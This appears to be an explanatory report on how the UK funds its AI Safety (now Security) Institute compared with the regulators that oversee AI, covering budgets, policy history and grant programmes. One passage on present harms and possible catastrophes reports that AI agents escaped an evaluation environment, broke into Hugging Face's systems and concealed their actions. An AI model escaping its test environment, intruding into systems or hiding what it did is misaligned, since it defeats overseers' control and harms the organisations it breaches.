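# UK funding for the AI Safety Institute and for the regulators that oversee AI

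## How the UK divides AI oversight between regulators and a research institute

On 6 February 2024 the UK government announced £10 million to prepare the country's regulators for artificial intelligence (AI). The press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, also reported a £100 million investment in the new AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced AI models and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Critics have cited the two figures as evidence that Britain funded research into uncertain future dangers ahead of protection from existing harms.

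The sums are not directly comparable, because the £100 million went into building a new research organisation, while the £10 million was added to the regulators' existing budgets. The larger regulators spend many times £10 million every year.

The type of funding also affects what a regulator can do. Grant-in-aid is money a government department pays a public body each year to run itself. Fee or levy funding is money a regulator collects from the organisations it regulates, as the financial regulator does from banks and insurers. One-off funding, such as the £10 million, pays for a project or a limited period without changing the body's regular budget. A regulator can use one-off money to commission a software tool, but using it to hire permanent staff would be risky.

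### The white paper of March 2023

The arrangement dates from 29 March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy that often comes before a new law. Here ministers did not intend to legislate, at least at first. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), they asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields:

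- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and resist attack throughout its life, and the people behind it should keep checking its risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, to a degree that suits the risk, how the system reaches its results.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
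- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- Contestability and redress: people should have a way to challenge a harmful decision.

Ministers chose existing regulators to oversee AI because they thought the risk depended more on how AI was used than on the technology itself. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs less scrutiny than a similar one used in medical diagnosis, and a health regulator knows more about diagnosis than a general AI regulator would. The UK government also argued that a new cross-sector body would bring "complexity and confusion" and would probably conflict with the work of the expert regulators. Ministers also wanted AI companies to set up in Britain and feared that early legislation would burden those companies.

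The same fear is why the principles had no statutory force. Regulators were to apply them with their existing powers and resources, and the policy gave the public no new rights or routes to redress. Ministers expected to add a legal duty later, requiring regulators to show "due regard" to the principles, but kept the option of dropping it if the voluntary version worked. Some regulators had already told the government that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles.

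In the white paper, the UK government acknowledged that many regulators were short of technical expertise in AI and of knowledge about how AI uses cut across different bodies of law. The £10 million was meant to ease this shortage. Ministers also accepted that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall squarely within any one regulator's remit, because other firms can build so many different products on them. They judged it premature to regulate such models directly. The plan therefore left the most general and most capable systems without an obvious overseer, and AISI came to study those systems.

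### Which regulators are involved

At least 13 UK regulators have remits that touch AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), an account of a parliamentary hearing that February. None of them exists solely to regulate AI. These six come up most often:

| Regulator | Field | Reach | Typical AI question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which is becoming the Information Commission | Data protection | Whole economy | May a firm train a model on personal data? |
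| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Equality and human rights law | Whole economy, Great Britain | Does a hiring tool discriminate? |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition and consumer law | Whole economy | Do a few developers dominate the market? |
| Ofcom | Telecoms, broadcasting and online safety | Communications | Does a platform remove illegal deepfakes? |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial services | One sector | Is an automated credit decision fair to the customer? |
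| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Medicines and medical devices | One sector | Is diagnostic software safe? |

Some regulators in this system work across sectors, so the common description of it as "sectoral" is only loosely right. The ICO deals with almost any organisation that handles personal data, whether a hospital trust or a letting agency, and the EHRC enforces equality law against employers and service providers of every kind. Many of the complaints about AI and individual rights go to these two bodies.

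There is little co-ordination between the regulators. Four of them (the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom) have worked together since 2020 through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which shares knowledge among its members and has no authority over the other regulators. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI, and that the resulting gaps will leave some people with a real grievance and no redress. The committee wants a new regulator, but the existing regulators have resisted this and favour better co-ordination instead.

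### What the institute can and cannot do

Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, around the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team ministers had set up earlier that year. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government gave the institute three jobs in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023): to test advanced AI systems, to do basic research on making them safer, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as AI minister, Narayan (2026) said the institute employed over a hundred technical experts.

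AISI is a directorate of a government department and has no statute of its own. According to its founding document, it "is not a regulator". Its staff do not certify systems as safe, and they are not responsible for a company's decision to release one. They can test models because the companies agree to it. The leading developers promised the Taskforce priority access to their systems in 2023, but the government said only that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

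Three years on, developers' cooperation with the institute was still voluntary. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) rated the institute highly effective but noted that it relies on developers' goodwill, and they thought its early access to new models was under threat. AISI cannot force a company to hand over a model, and it cannot fine companies or ban their products.

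The UK government may gain statutory powers to access AI models. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported in October that the government had tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in the UK's arrangements.

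A biased hiring tool shows how much the regulators and the research institute differ. The UK government's white paper used a similar case, of a recruitment company that sells software for shortlisting candidates from application forms. Suppose the software learned from past hiring decisions and therefore marks women down.

The EHRC can investigate the company or the employers who use its software under equality law. If it finds discrimination, it can issue a notice requiring them to correct it and can ask a court for an order. The ICO can demand to know how the system handles applicants' data, order the company to stop, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A rejected candidate can also bring a claim to an employment tribunal.

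AISI might never come across the software. Its remit covers single-purpose systems only if they have a high potential for harm. If the recruiter had built its product on a frontier model, and the model's developer co-operated, AISI's researchers could measure bias in the model's outputs and send the results to the developer and the EHRC, but they could not make the recruiter change its software.

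Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC cannot approve or refuse a new AI product in advance, as Computer Weekly reported from the February hearing; their powers concern what organisations do with a product once it is in use. Medical devices are an exception, since the riskier ones need outside approval before sale. The regulators told the committee that equality law already covers most AI discrimination but that they lack the staff and money to look for it, so although they can punish misuse, they usually act after something has gone wrong. The institute's researchers may see a powerful model before its release but cannot stop the release.

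### Present harms and possible catastrophes

The dispute about funding concerns two sets of risks, one of which is harm that AI is already doing to identifiable people. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence on sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and facial recognition in public places without consent. Legally, these are mostly questions of discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. They are hard to pursue, partly because people often do not know that an AI system was involved.

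The other set consists of possible catastrophes from frontier AI. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or mount large-scale cyberattacks, or it might act on its own in ways its operators could not stop. In the white paper, the UK government classed existential risks from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever people can) as "high impact but low probability". Experts still disagree about much of this. In *AI safety*, a neutral House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) recorded continuing debate over whether AI more intelligent than any human is possible and, if it is, whether anyone could control it.

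As a first approximation, the regulators deal with present harms and the institute deals with potential catastrophes. But the founding plan for AISI also covered biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination, so its budget is not only for hypothetical disasters. Some of the hypothetical dangers have also begun to happen on a smaller scale. Rough recounted that in the summer of 2026, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation, broke into the systems of the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. This was not a catastrophe, but it is close to what the institute's founders had in mind in 2023 when they put "loss of control" on the list of things to test for. By October 2026, ministers were treating loss of control as a risk to hospitals and utilities and considering how to cover it in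 law, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

### Three prime ministers and a departmental break-up

Responsibility for all this has moved between governments and, more recently, between departments:

- February and March 2023: Sunak creates the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which publishes the white paper the following month.
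- November 2023: AISI opens inside DSIT.
- February 2024: ministers announce the £10 million and, for the first time, set out initial thinking on binding requirements for developers of the most advanced models.
- July 2024: Labour wins the general election under Keir Starmer, with a manifesto promise of "binding regulation" for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models.
- February 2025: Starmer's government renames AISI the AI Security Institute.
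- July 2026: Andy Burnham succeeds Starmer as prime minister and breaks up DSIT.

Labour had not kept its manifesto promise by October 2026. Rough noted that the closest measure was a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not yet used that power.

Burnham's reorganisation split DSIT's responsibilities among three departments, according to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July. Science and innovation went to the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). Telecoms and online safety went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. On 21 July, Civil Service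 World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) had presented the change as a merger of DSIT with the business department. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that the new prime minister had "scattered" responsibility for technology policy.

The break-up of DSIT gave AI more weight in government. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister at DSIT, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence on 20 July, with a joint post in the Cabinet Office and DBIST and the right to attend Cabinet. The AI Security Institute's website still describes it as a directorate of DSIT. The institute's spending before the break-up is recorded in DSIT's accounts, and later spending should appear under the Cabinet Office.

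## How the institute's budget was built up

Ministers announced the £100 million in April 2023, seven months before AISI opened, and gave it to a new body called the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, which include large language models, are systems that other firms can adapt to many tasks. In the press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (2023), the government called the sum "initial start-up funding" and said it came on top of £900 million for computing in that spring's Budget.

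Three later announcements also mention £100 million, almost certainly the same money. They are *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), which introduced the taskforce's chair; AISI's launch document of November 2023; and the press release of February 2024. The £100 million figure was already ten months old when ministers presented it alongside the regulators' £10 million in February 2024.

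### What the first £100 million covered

The money was for more than safety research. In April 2023 ministers wanted the taskforce to speed up Britain's own capability in foundation models as well as make the technology safe. They renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce later that year, then divided its work when they turned it into AISI. The institute took on safety research and testing. Policy staff in DSIT kept the jobs of finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, according to the UK government's launch document. Some of the £100 million may have paid for those two jobs, in which case the institute's share was smaller than the headline figure.

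The £100 million probably covered two financial years (April to March), 2023–24 and 2024–25, an average of £50 million a year. In the launch document, the UK government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade", so the taskforce already had money for 2024–25, its second financial year.

The promise held only if AISI kept showing that it needed that level of public money. Ministers also did not state the 2024–25 amount, so readers of the launch document could not tell how much the promise was worth in each later year.

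Actual spending by the taskforce and the institute in those first two years is hard to establish. The research budget tables that DSIT published in 2025 start with 2025–26. AISI has no published accounts of its own, and its early spending is included in DSIT's much larger total. The spending is unlikely to have been split evenly between the two years, because the taskforce started from nothing and had to recruit its researchers.

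DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request put the department's cost for the two-day Bletchley Park summit at £27.7 million, all in 2023–24. DSIT did not state whether any of this came out of the £100 million in start-up money. If all of it did, the summit took more than a quarter of that money and left an average of about £36 million a year for research and staff.

### £66 million, then £60 million a year

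DSIT published a firm annual figure for the institute in April 2025, two months after the change of name that Kyle (2025) explained to the chair of the Commons science committee in *Letter AI Security Institute*. In *DSIT research and development (R&D) allocations for 2025/2026*, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for the year and described this as "continued investment". This was a little under 0.5% of the department's £13.9 billion R&D budget. The same budget gave £310 million to the Met Office, the national weather service, and £184 million to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research.

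The Spending Review of June 2025, the Treasury exercise that sets departments' budgets for several years at a time, gave AISI £240 million for the next four years. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) described the review as the first "zero-based" one in nearly 18 years, meaning that departments had to justify all their spending rather than start from last year's total. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, AISI's money was part of a £2 billion settlement for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for building up the AI industry and increasing use of the technology. AISI's share was 12%, and up to £500 million was to go to a Sovereign AI Unit to back British AI companies.

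In October 2025 DSIT (2025) set out plans to give the institute £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, in *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030*. That is £6 million (9%) less than in 2025–26. If prices rose by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029–30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025–26 prices, 16% less than the institute's 2025–26 budget.

According to a footnote to AISI's line, the funding reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations" over the period. DSIT was planning for an institute of roughly constant size, even though it expected the models the institute tests to become much more capable. It did not explain how a smaller sum would maintain the same operations. Perhaps the £66 million included some one-off costs, or the department expected savings.

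AISI's budget was one of only two due to fall in cash terms between 2025–26 and 2029–30, out of nine organisations and programmes listed by DSIT. The other seven were due to rise, with ARIA's going from £184 million to £400 million. The UK's contribution to European Union research programmes was also due to fall, and DSIT attributed that fall to the end of a temporary guarantee scheme and an automatic correction in Britain's favour.

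By autumn 2025, the government planned to keep the institute's funding level in cash terms, which meant a slow decline after inflation. This does not fit well with a Treasury minister's letter from early that year, published as UK Parliament's *FST letter on AI governance*, which said the government was committed to "supporting and growing" the institute and to making it a statutory body.

The £60 million a year was not fixed. DSIT warned that its figures were a guide. It planned to move money between years when projects ran late, take back money that programmes failed to spend, and shift funds from weaker investments to stronger ones. AISI's budget could rise or fall under these rules without any public announcement.

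### The extra £120 million of October 2026

The institute gained a large sum a year later, this time with an announcement. On 24 October 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, promised AISI "an additional £120 million" in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). He delivered the Budget four days later, and Koopman's City AM article *Budget 2026* (2026) listed the £120 million among its measures.

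The period is less clear. HM Treasury attached no years to the £120 million, although in the same announcement it gave a yearly figure, £10 million, for research on how AI will change jobs. The difference matters a good deal to the size of the institute:

- If the money covers the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, it adds £40 million a year and takes AISI's annual budget to £100 million.
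- If it also covers 2026–27, it adds £30 million a year, for a total of £90 million.
- If the institute is to spend it over two years, its budget would double to £120 million in each, and then fall back to £60 million.

In the first case, AISI's annual budget would for the first time be as large as the sum it was launched with. In all three cases, its planned funding for the four years to March 2030 rises by half, from £240 million to £360 million, if "additional" means on top of the existing plan.

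The two plans differed partly in the amount of work they covered. In October 2025 DSIT had budgeted for the institute's existing operations. By October 2026 ministers also wanted it to help develop technical standards for AI, a task Narayan linked to Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Cabinet Office also had AISI working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the government should respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. HM Treasury said the new money was for testing and technical standards.

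AISI's £120 million belonged to a package that Koopman put at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. The other security measures in it were:

- £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, of which £100 million was for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.
- £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure.
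- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in cyber defence.
- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.
- £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools, local authorities and other public services.

The £40 million unit will do similar work to AISI's on loss of control, except that it will deal with systems that have already escaped. From 2026, therefore, AISI's budget no longer covers everything the government spends on the risks of frontier AI.

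Put together, the published sums look like this:

| Period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 and, most likely, 2024–25 | £100 million | Start-up funding for the taskforce that became AISI; some may have gone to work that stayed in DSIT |
| 2025–26 | £66 million | DSIT allocation |
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240 million, at £60 million a year | DSIT plan following the 2025 Spending Review |
| No years given | £120 million | Addition announced in October 2026 |

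These come to £526 million. All but the first row are plans, and what the institute goes on to spend may differ.

### What the money buys

DSIT's tables do not split AISI's line into pay, computing and grants. Other documents show the main items, but mostly not what they cost.

The first cost is staff. The institute has to pay its hundred or more technical experts, as well as the managers and policy staff that a government body needs. If a hundred experts cost £150,000 each per year, including pensions and employer's taxes, the bill would be £15 million, a quarter of the £60 million budget. The £150,000 is an assumption, not a published rate, but even if the true cost were 50% higher, most of the budget would be left for other things.

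Part of the rest goes on testing models. Some of AISI's tests run automatically, and others need people to design attacks by hand to check whether a system's safeguards hold. Some also require specialists in chemistry, biology or cyber security. The UK government planned from the start to run some evaluations with outside organisations. The institute also houses the secretariat for the international report on the science of AI safety chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist.

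AISI spends part of its budget on research grants. Its Systemic Safety Grants provide up to £200,000 for projects that address the risks of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2024 answer to a parliamentary question (Clark, 2024). Another programme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, pays up to £200,000 a project for work on problems such as the misuse of AI and the failure of critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That would support 25 projects if each received the maximum. This programme is a minor part of AISI's spending, since the whole £5 million equals about 8% of the institute's budget for 2025–26.

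### Computers, models and people from elsewhere

AISI has more resources than its budget shows, because the budget excludes some of its most expensive inputs, including computing power. The institute has priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. In its 2025–26 allocations, DSIT counted the AI Research Resource under UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that funds most public research, rather than under AISI. The 2025 Spending Review also funded a twentyfold expansion of the resource, Civil Service World reported, and that money is separate from the institute's £240 million.

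Access to the models is the other big item. Developers let AISI's researchers test systems that outsiders cannot yet buy and that may have no market price. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of advanced models, after work with the leading developers and the US government. A research group that had to pay commercial rates for this kind of testing would need a larger budget, and it still could not test models that are not yet on sale.

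The October 2026 package gives some idea of what model use can be worth. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide the new AI biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits, which are prepaid use of their systems. That is at most twice the £100 million in cash that the government is putting into the laboratory, and more than three times AISI's planned annual budget of £60 million. The credits are for the laboratory, so they do not count towards AISI's total. The £200 million figure depends on the prices that the two companies set, and the credits probably cost them less than that to provide.

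AISI can also bring in staff from outside, who cost it little if their employers keep paying their salaries. When AISI launched, the UK government was arranging for companies to lend staff to the institute, and civil society groups had offered to do the same. The institute also draws on defence and national security experts already on the government's payroll.

It would be wrong to add all this to the cash budget, because it is a different kind of resource. Ministers cannot plan around voluntary access to models in the way they can around £60 million a year, and AISI could not turn that access into salaries or grants if its priorities changed.

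### Why the money counts as research spending

From the beginning, the UK government intended to pay for AISI out of its R&D budget, which was due to reach £20 billion in 2024–25. AISI's work fits that budget because finding out what a new model can do, and devising tests to measure it, adds to knowledge as university research does. Routinely testing products against a fixed standard, which is not AISI's role, would be harder to describe as research.

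The R&D label has practical effects because the Treasury divides public money into day-to-day and capital budgets. Day-to-day budgets pay for salaries, rent and the running of services, while capital budgets pay for things that last, such as roads and buildings. National accounting rules treat research as an investment because the knowledge it produces stays useful for years, so most R&D money counts as capital.

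Departments can also pay salaries from capital budgets if the work counts as R&D. Prospect, a trade union whose members include government scientists, made this point in an analysis of the 2025 increase in defence spending. It expected the defence capital budget to grow by an average of 7% a year in real terms over five years and the day-to-day budget by only 1%, so most civilian staff would see little of the increase. Much of AISI's research staff should qualify for capital funding on the same R&D basis.

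It probably does not cover all of AISI's spending. A single commitment can include both capital and day-to-day money. For example, a DSIT budget memorandum published by UK Parliament shows that the department received £141 million of capital and £15.2 million of day-to-day money for Eutelsat, a satellite company, both for science and research. DSIT did not publish such a split for AISI. However, AISI's allocation runs to 2029–30, which suggests that most of it is capital, because the 2025 Spending Review set capital budgets up to that year but day-to-day budgets only up to 2028–29.

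Capital has been easier to get than day-to-day funding. Under the "stability rule", one of the government's two main fiscal rules, tax revenue has to cover day-to-day spending, so investment does not count directly against it. The other, the "investment rule", concerns public debt. In HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government expected to meet the stability rule in 2029–30 with £15 billion to spare and the investment rule with £24 billion to spare. It was also investing over £120 billion more in this Parliament than its predecessor had planned, so a minister asking for research money is seeking a kind of spending the government has already decided to increase.

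Research funding has also had political protection. The autumn 2024 Budget raised DSIT's R&D budget by 8.5% in real terms, which the science secretary, Peter Kyle, attributed to a difficult decision by the chancellor in remarks published by UK Parliament. In April 2025, DSIT said the government was protecting record R&D investment of £20.4 billion across all departments despite "an extremely difficult fiscal position".

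By contrast, an ICO investigator or an EHRC lawyer who handles complaints is not doing research, so the salary has to come from a day-to-day budget or from fees. Treasury rules normally prevent a department from moving capital into day-to-day spending, so officials could not simply have used £10 million of AISI's research money to hire investigators. When AISI bids for funds, it competes most directly with UKRI, ARIA and the Met Office, not with the regulators.

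That weakens the idea that every pound for the institute was withheld from enforcement. It does not refute the complaint, because ministers decide at each Spending Review how to split money between capital and day-to-day budgets, and the Treasury can allow exceptions to its own rules. The government could have paid for more enforcement staff, but only from a tighter budget.

Protection for research as a whole did not guarantee AISI's budget, which was due to shrink even though DSIT's R&D budget was due to grow in real terms to 2029–30. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office separates it from the rest of the science budget. This should not change how the Treasury classifies the money, which depends on the work rather than the department that pays for it. But AISI will go into the next spending review, which ministers promised in the October 2026 Budget, from a department whose main business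 is not research.

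## What the £10 million for regulators was for

On 6 February 2024 ministers announced "over £100 million" to support regulators and advance AI research, and about nine-tenths of it was for research. In its press release and its formal response to the white paper consultation, the UK government broke the money down as follows:

- £80 million for nine research hubs, in fields such as healthcare, chemistry and mathematics
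- £19 million for 21 projects to develop trustworthy AI products
- £10 million for regulators' AI skills and tools
- £9 million for a research partnership with the United States on responsible AI
- £2 million for arts and humanities research on what responsible AI means in areas such as policing and education

These items total £120 million, so the regulators' share is 8%. The £19 million came from an existing UKRI fund, so ministers may have left it out of the headline figure. Without it, the regulators' share is 10%.

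Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, told peers the same afternoon that UKRI had allocated the money for the research hubs independently of ministers (Communications and Digital Committee, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). Regulators stood to gain from it only indirectly, because UKRI had promised to improve their links with the researchers it funds.

The headline figure was easy to misread. The trade magazine Comms Business headlined its story *Regulators given £100m in AI support*, although the article itself gave the correct £10 million. On the same day, UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI* described a £100 million boost to AI research, probably the combined total for the hubs, the 21 projects and the humanities research. AISI's £100 million was separate funding.

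### From announcement to spending

The £10 million was meant to reduce the differences in how well regulators were prepared for AI. In the consultation response, the UK government said some regulators already had the right expertise while others were "less prepared". It expected the money to pay for research and practical tools, including some that several regulators could share. For example, the EHRC and the ICO might have commissioned software that sends matched job applications through a hiring tool and checks whether the tool scores women lower. Donelan told the peers that the money would also help with skills.

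Software of that kind would be useful to an investigator, but the government did not offer to pay for investigators, lawyers or court cases.

Ministers also announced the sum before deciding how to share it out. They named no recipients and set out no application process, saying only that they would work with regulators "in the coming months" to find the best uses. An MP later asked how much of the money DSIT had allocated. The reply, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, dates from spring 2024, judging by its wording. DSIT was then still designing the allocation mechanism. It expected to launch the fund that summer and to allocate the money over two financial years, 2024–25 and 2025–26. An equal split between 13 regulators would have given each about £385,000 a year.

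DSIT had not decided that spring how to distribute the money, so regulators had probably received little or none of it when the government changed after the general election on 4 July.

Labour ministers announced AI money for regulators in September 2025 but did not say whether it came out of the £10 million. They may have cancelled the original fund, absorbed it into other budgets or relaunched a smaller version under a new name. A relaunch would fit the dates, because the new awards fell in 2025–26, the second of the two years DSIT had planned for. Unless payments appear in DSIT's accounts under another heading, the £10 million is best treated as money that was promised, with no evidence that it was paid.

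### Plans, a central team and an advice service

To find out what the regulators lacked, ministers also wrote to some of them, including Ofcom and the CMA, and asked each to publish a plan by 30 April 2024. Each plan was meant to cover the AI risks in the regulator's field and its response to them, the skills it had and those it needed, and its work for the next 12 months. The ICO, the FCA and the CMA published theirs that April.

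The deadline for the plans fell before the fund was due to open, which made sense because the plans could show where money was most needed. The government also meant to use them to help decide whether to give regulators a legal duty to apply the white paper's principles.

The government was building a central team inside DSIT to support the regulators. It had recruited people with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law to monitor AI risks across the economy and draw up a risk register that every regulator could use. In a statement to Parliament, ministers also promised a steering committee of officials and key regulators to co-ordinate the work (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 6th February 2024*, 2024).

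The number of people working on AI at DSIT grew from about 20 in February 2023 to more than 160, including AISI's staff, by the end of that year. DSIT planned to have over 270 in 2024.

DSIT also promised to review gaps in the regulators' powers, but it seems to have produced no overall assessment. Two years later, Chi Onwurah, then chair of the Commons science committee, asked about the review at a hearing recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Narayan replied that he had not seen a single overall review of the gaps for AI. He said the government had looked for gaps one type of harm at a time, and had found and acted on one in online safety.

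The advice service for businesses opened on schedule in April 2024, when the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) launched its AI and Digital Hub. Through the hub, the DRCF's four members gave joint advice to innovators. A company building an AI financial adviser, for instance, could ask the ICO and the FCA together about customer data and financial rules. The service was a year-long pilot, according to *Turning regulatory clarity into a competitive edge* by the law firm Freshfields. It was for innovators, so a person with a complaint about an AI system still had to work out which regulator to approach.

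### New funds under Labour

Labour set up the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) within DSIT in October 2024 to help new technologies reach the market sooner. In its first annual report, RIO described its remit as making sure that regulation enables innovation "rather than obstructing it" (Regulatory Innovation Office, 2025). Ministers pointed to RIO when they replied to MPs who doubted that regulators had the capacity to oversee AI, according to *Governance of AI*, a summary of the reply by the law firm Wiggin.

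In January 2025 ministers accepted Matt Clifford's recommendation to fund regulators' AI capabilities, "some of which need urgent addressing". They had commissioned him to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Their response, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), did not specify an amount. Departments were to ask their regulators what they would need, and DSIT would assess the answers with the Treasury's help before the 2025 Spending Review.

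The first figure came on 3 September 2025, in the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, which promised regulators £2.7 million. By October the RIO put the total awarded that year through its new AI Capability Fund at £3.6 million. An award of £800,000 to the DRCF, announced alongside the £2.7 million, may account for most of the difference. Four of the projects were:

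| Recipient | Award | Project |
|---|---|---|
| DRCF | £800,000 | Prototype of a single online library of digital regulation |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | £261,028 | Trials of how to regulate AI in nuclear installations |
| Ofgem, the energy regulator | Not given | AI tool to speed up approvals for clean energy infrastructure |
| Civil Aviation Authority | Not given | AI analysis of air accident reports, and faster adoption of drones |

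The two awards with published amounts total £1.06 million, a little under 30% of the fund. The privacy regulator also received funding, according to *AI project funding for raft of UK regulators aims to lower hurdles* (Hersey, 2025).

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the plan published in January 2026, lists the £8.9 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund next to the £3.6 million AI Capability Fund as AI support for regulators. Counting the Pioneer Fund this way is generous, because it dates from 2018, is also open to local authorities, and pays for experiments in regulation whether or not they involve AI. Only the AI Capability Fund looks like a successor to the £10 million, and it is just over a third of the size.

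Labour has also encouraged regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. The MHRA's sandbox, AI Airlock, covers AI used as a medical device, and its second phase includes assistants that take notes for doctors or suggest diagnoses. Through a sandbox run with the chip company Nvidia, the FCA gives financial firms better data and technical help.

The government's own proposal, the AI Growth Lab, would go further by supervising the use of AI products that current rules hinder. It was still at the consultation stage in January 2026. In February 2026, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he was considering human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property as possible red lines for the lab.

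### Faster approvals and law enforcement

On 28 January 2026 the science secretary, Liz Kendall, asked 19 regulators for new AI plans by May. Narayan said in a written answer that Kendall wanted "clear, ambitious goals" for the safe adoption of AI, followed by annual reports on how each regulator had helped innovation and growth. The 2024 request had mainly covered the risks in each regulator's field and the skills the regulator lacked.

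The purpose of the money shifted in the same direction. Sunak's ministers offered the £10 million for tools to "address AI risks and opportunities". Under Labour, the £2.7 million was meant to help regulators "streamline the regulatory environment" and bring new technologies to market faster. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, spoke of "making regulators champions of British innovation".

Enforcement money pays for finding breaches of the law, investigating them and acting against those responsible. Ofgem's tool is for approvals, and the DRCF's library helps companies find the rules they have to follow. The other two are harder to classify, because a nuclear regulator that understands how AI can fail at sorting waste is better placed to keep people safe, and a close analysis of accident reports might reveal new hazards. But none of the four projects pays a regulator to investigate a company's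 use of AI.

Ministers have cited the fund when asked about enforcement. At the February 2026 hearing, Lord Murray of Blidworth asked whether existing routes to redress could cope if AI caused harm on a massive scale. Narayan said he worried that offenders would automate faster than the bodies trying to stop them, and he mentioned the AI Capability Fund as a way of helping regulators keep up. One of the fund's three objectives was to support the regulation of AI, so it could have paid for better ways of detecting harm. But the projects ministers publicised mostly had other aims, such as speeding up approvals. Faster approvals might free some staff for enforcement, but only if the regulator decides to move them.

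### What a seven-month grant can buy

The project that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ran with its grant is a good example of work that suits short-term funding. ONR applied on 30 June 2025 and ran the project from September 2025 to March 2026, according to its *ONR awarded quarter of a million pounds to develop AI capability* (2025). Its bid, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), proposed a sandbox to test AI on two tasks, interpreting X-ray images of welds and helping to separate intermediate-level nuclear waste from low-level waste.

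For each case, the ONR and the Environment Agency planned to outline a mock safety case, the argument an operator makes to show that its plant is safe. They would then work through it with companies and AI experts and publish a report by the end of March. The grant was to cover ONR specialists' time, an outside AI contractor, workshops and travel. These costs end with the project, but the report remains available to other regulators.

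Suppose the ONR had wanted two permanent AI specialists instead, at an assumed cost of £100,000 a year each, including pensions and employer's taxes. If recruitment took three months, they would have worked for only four months of the grant period, at a cost of about £67,000. The ONR could probably not have carried the remaining £194,000 of the grant into the next financial year. From April, it would have had to pay £200,000 a year for them from its regular budget.

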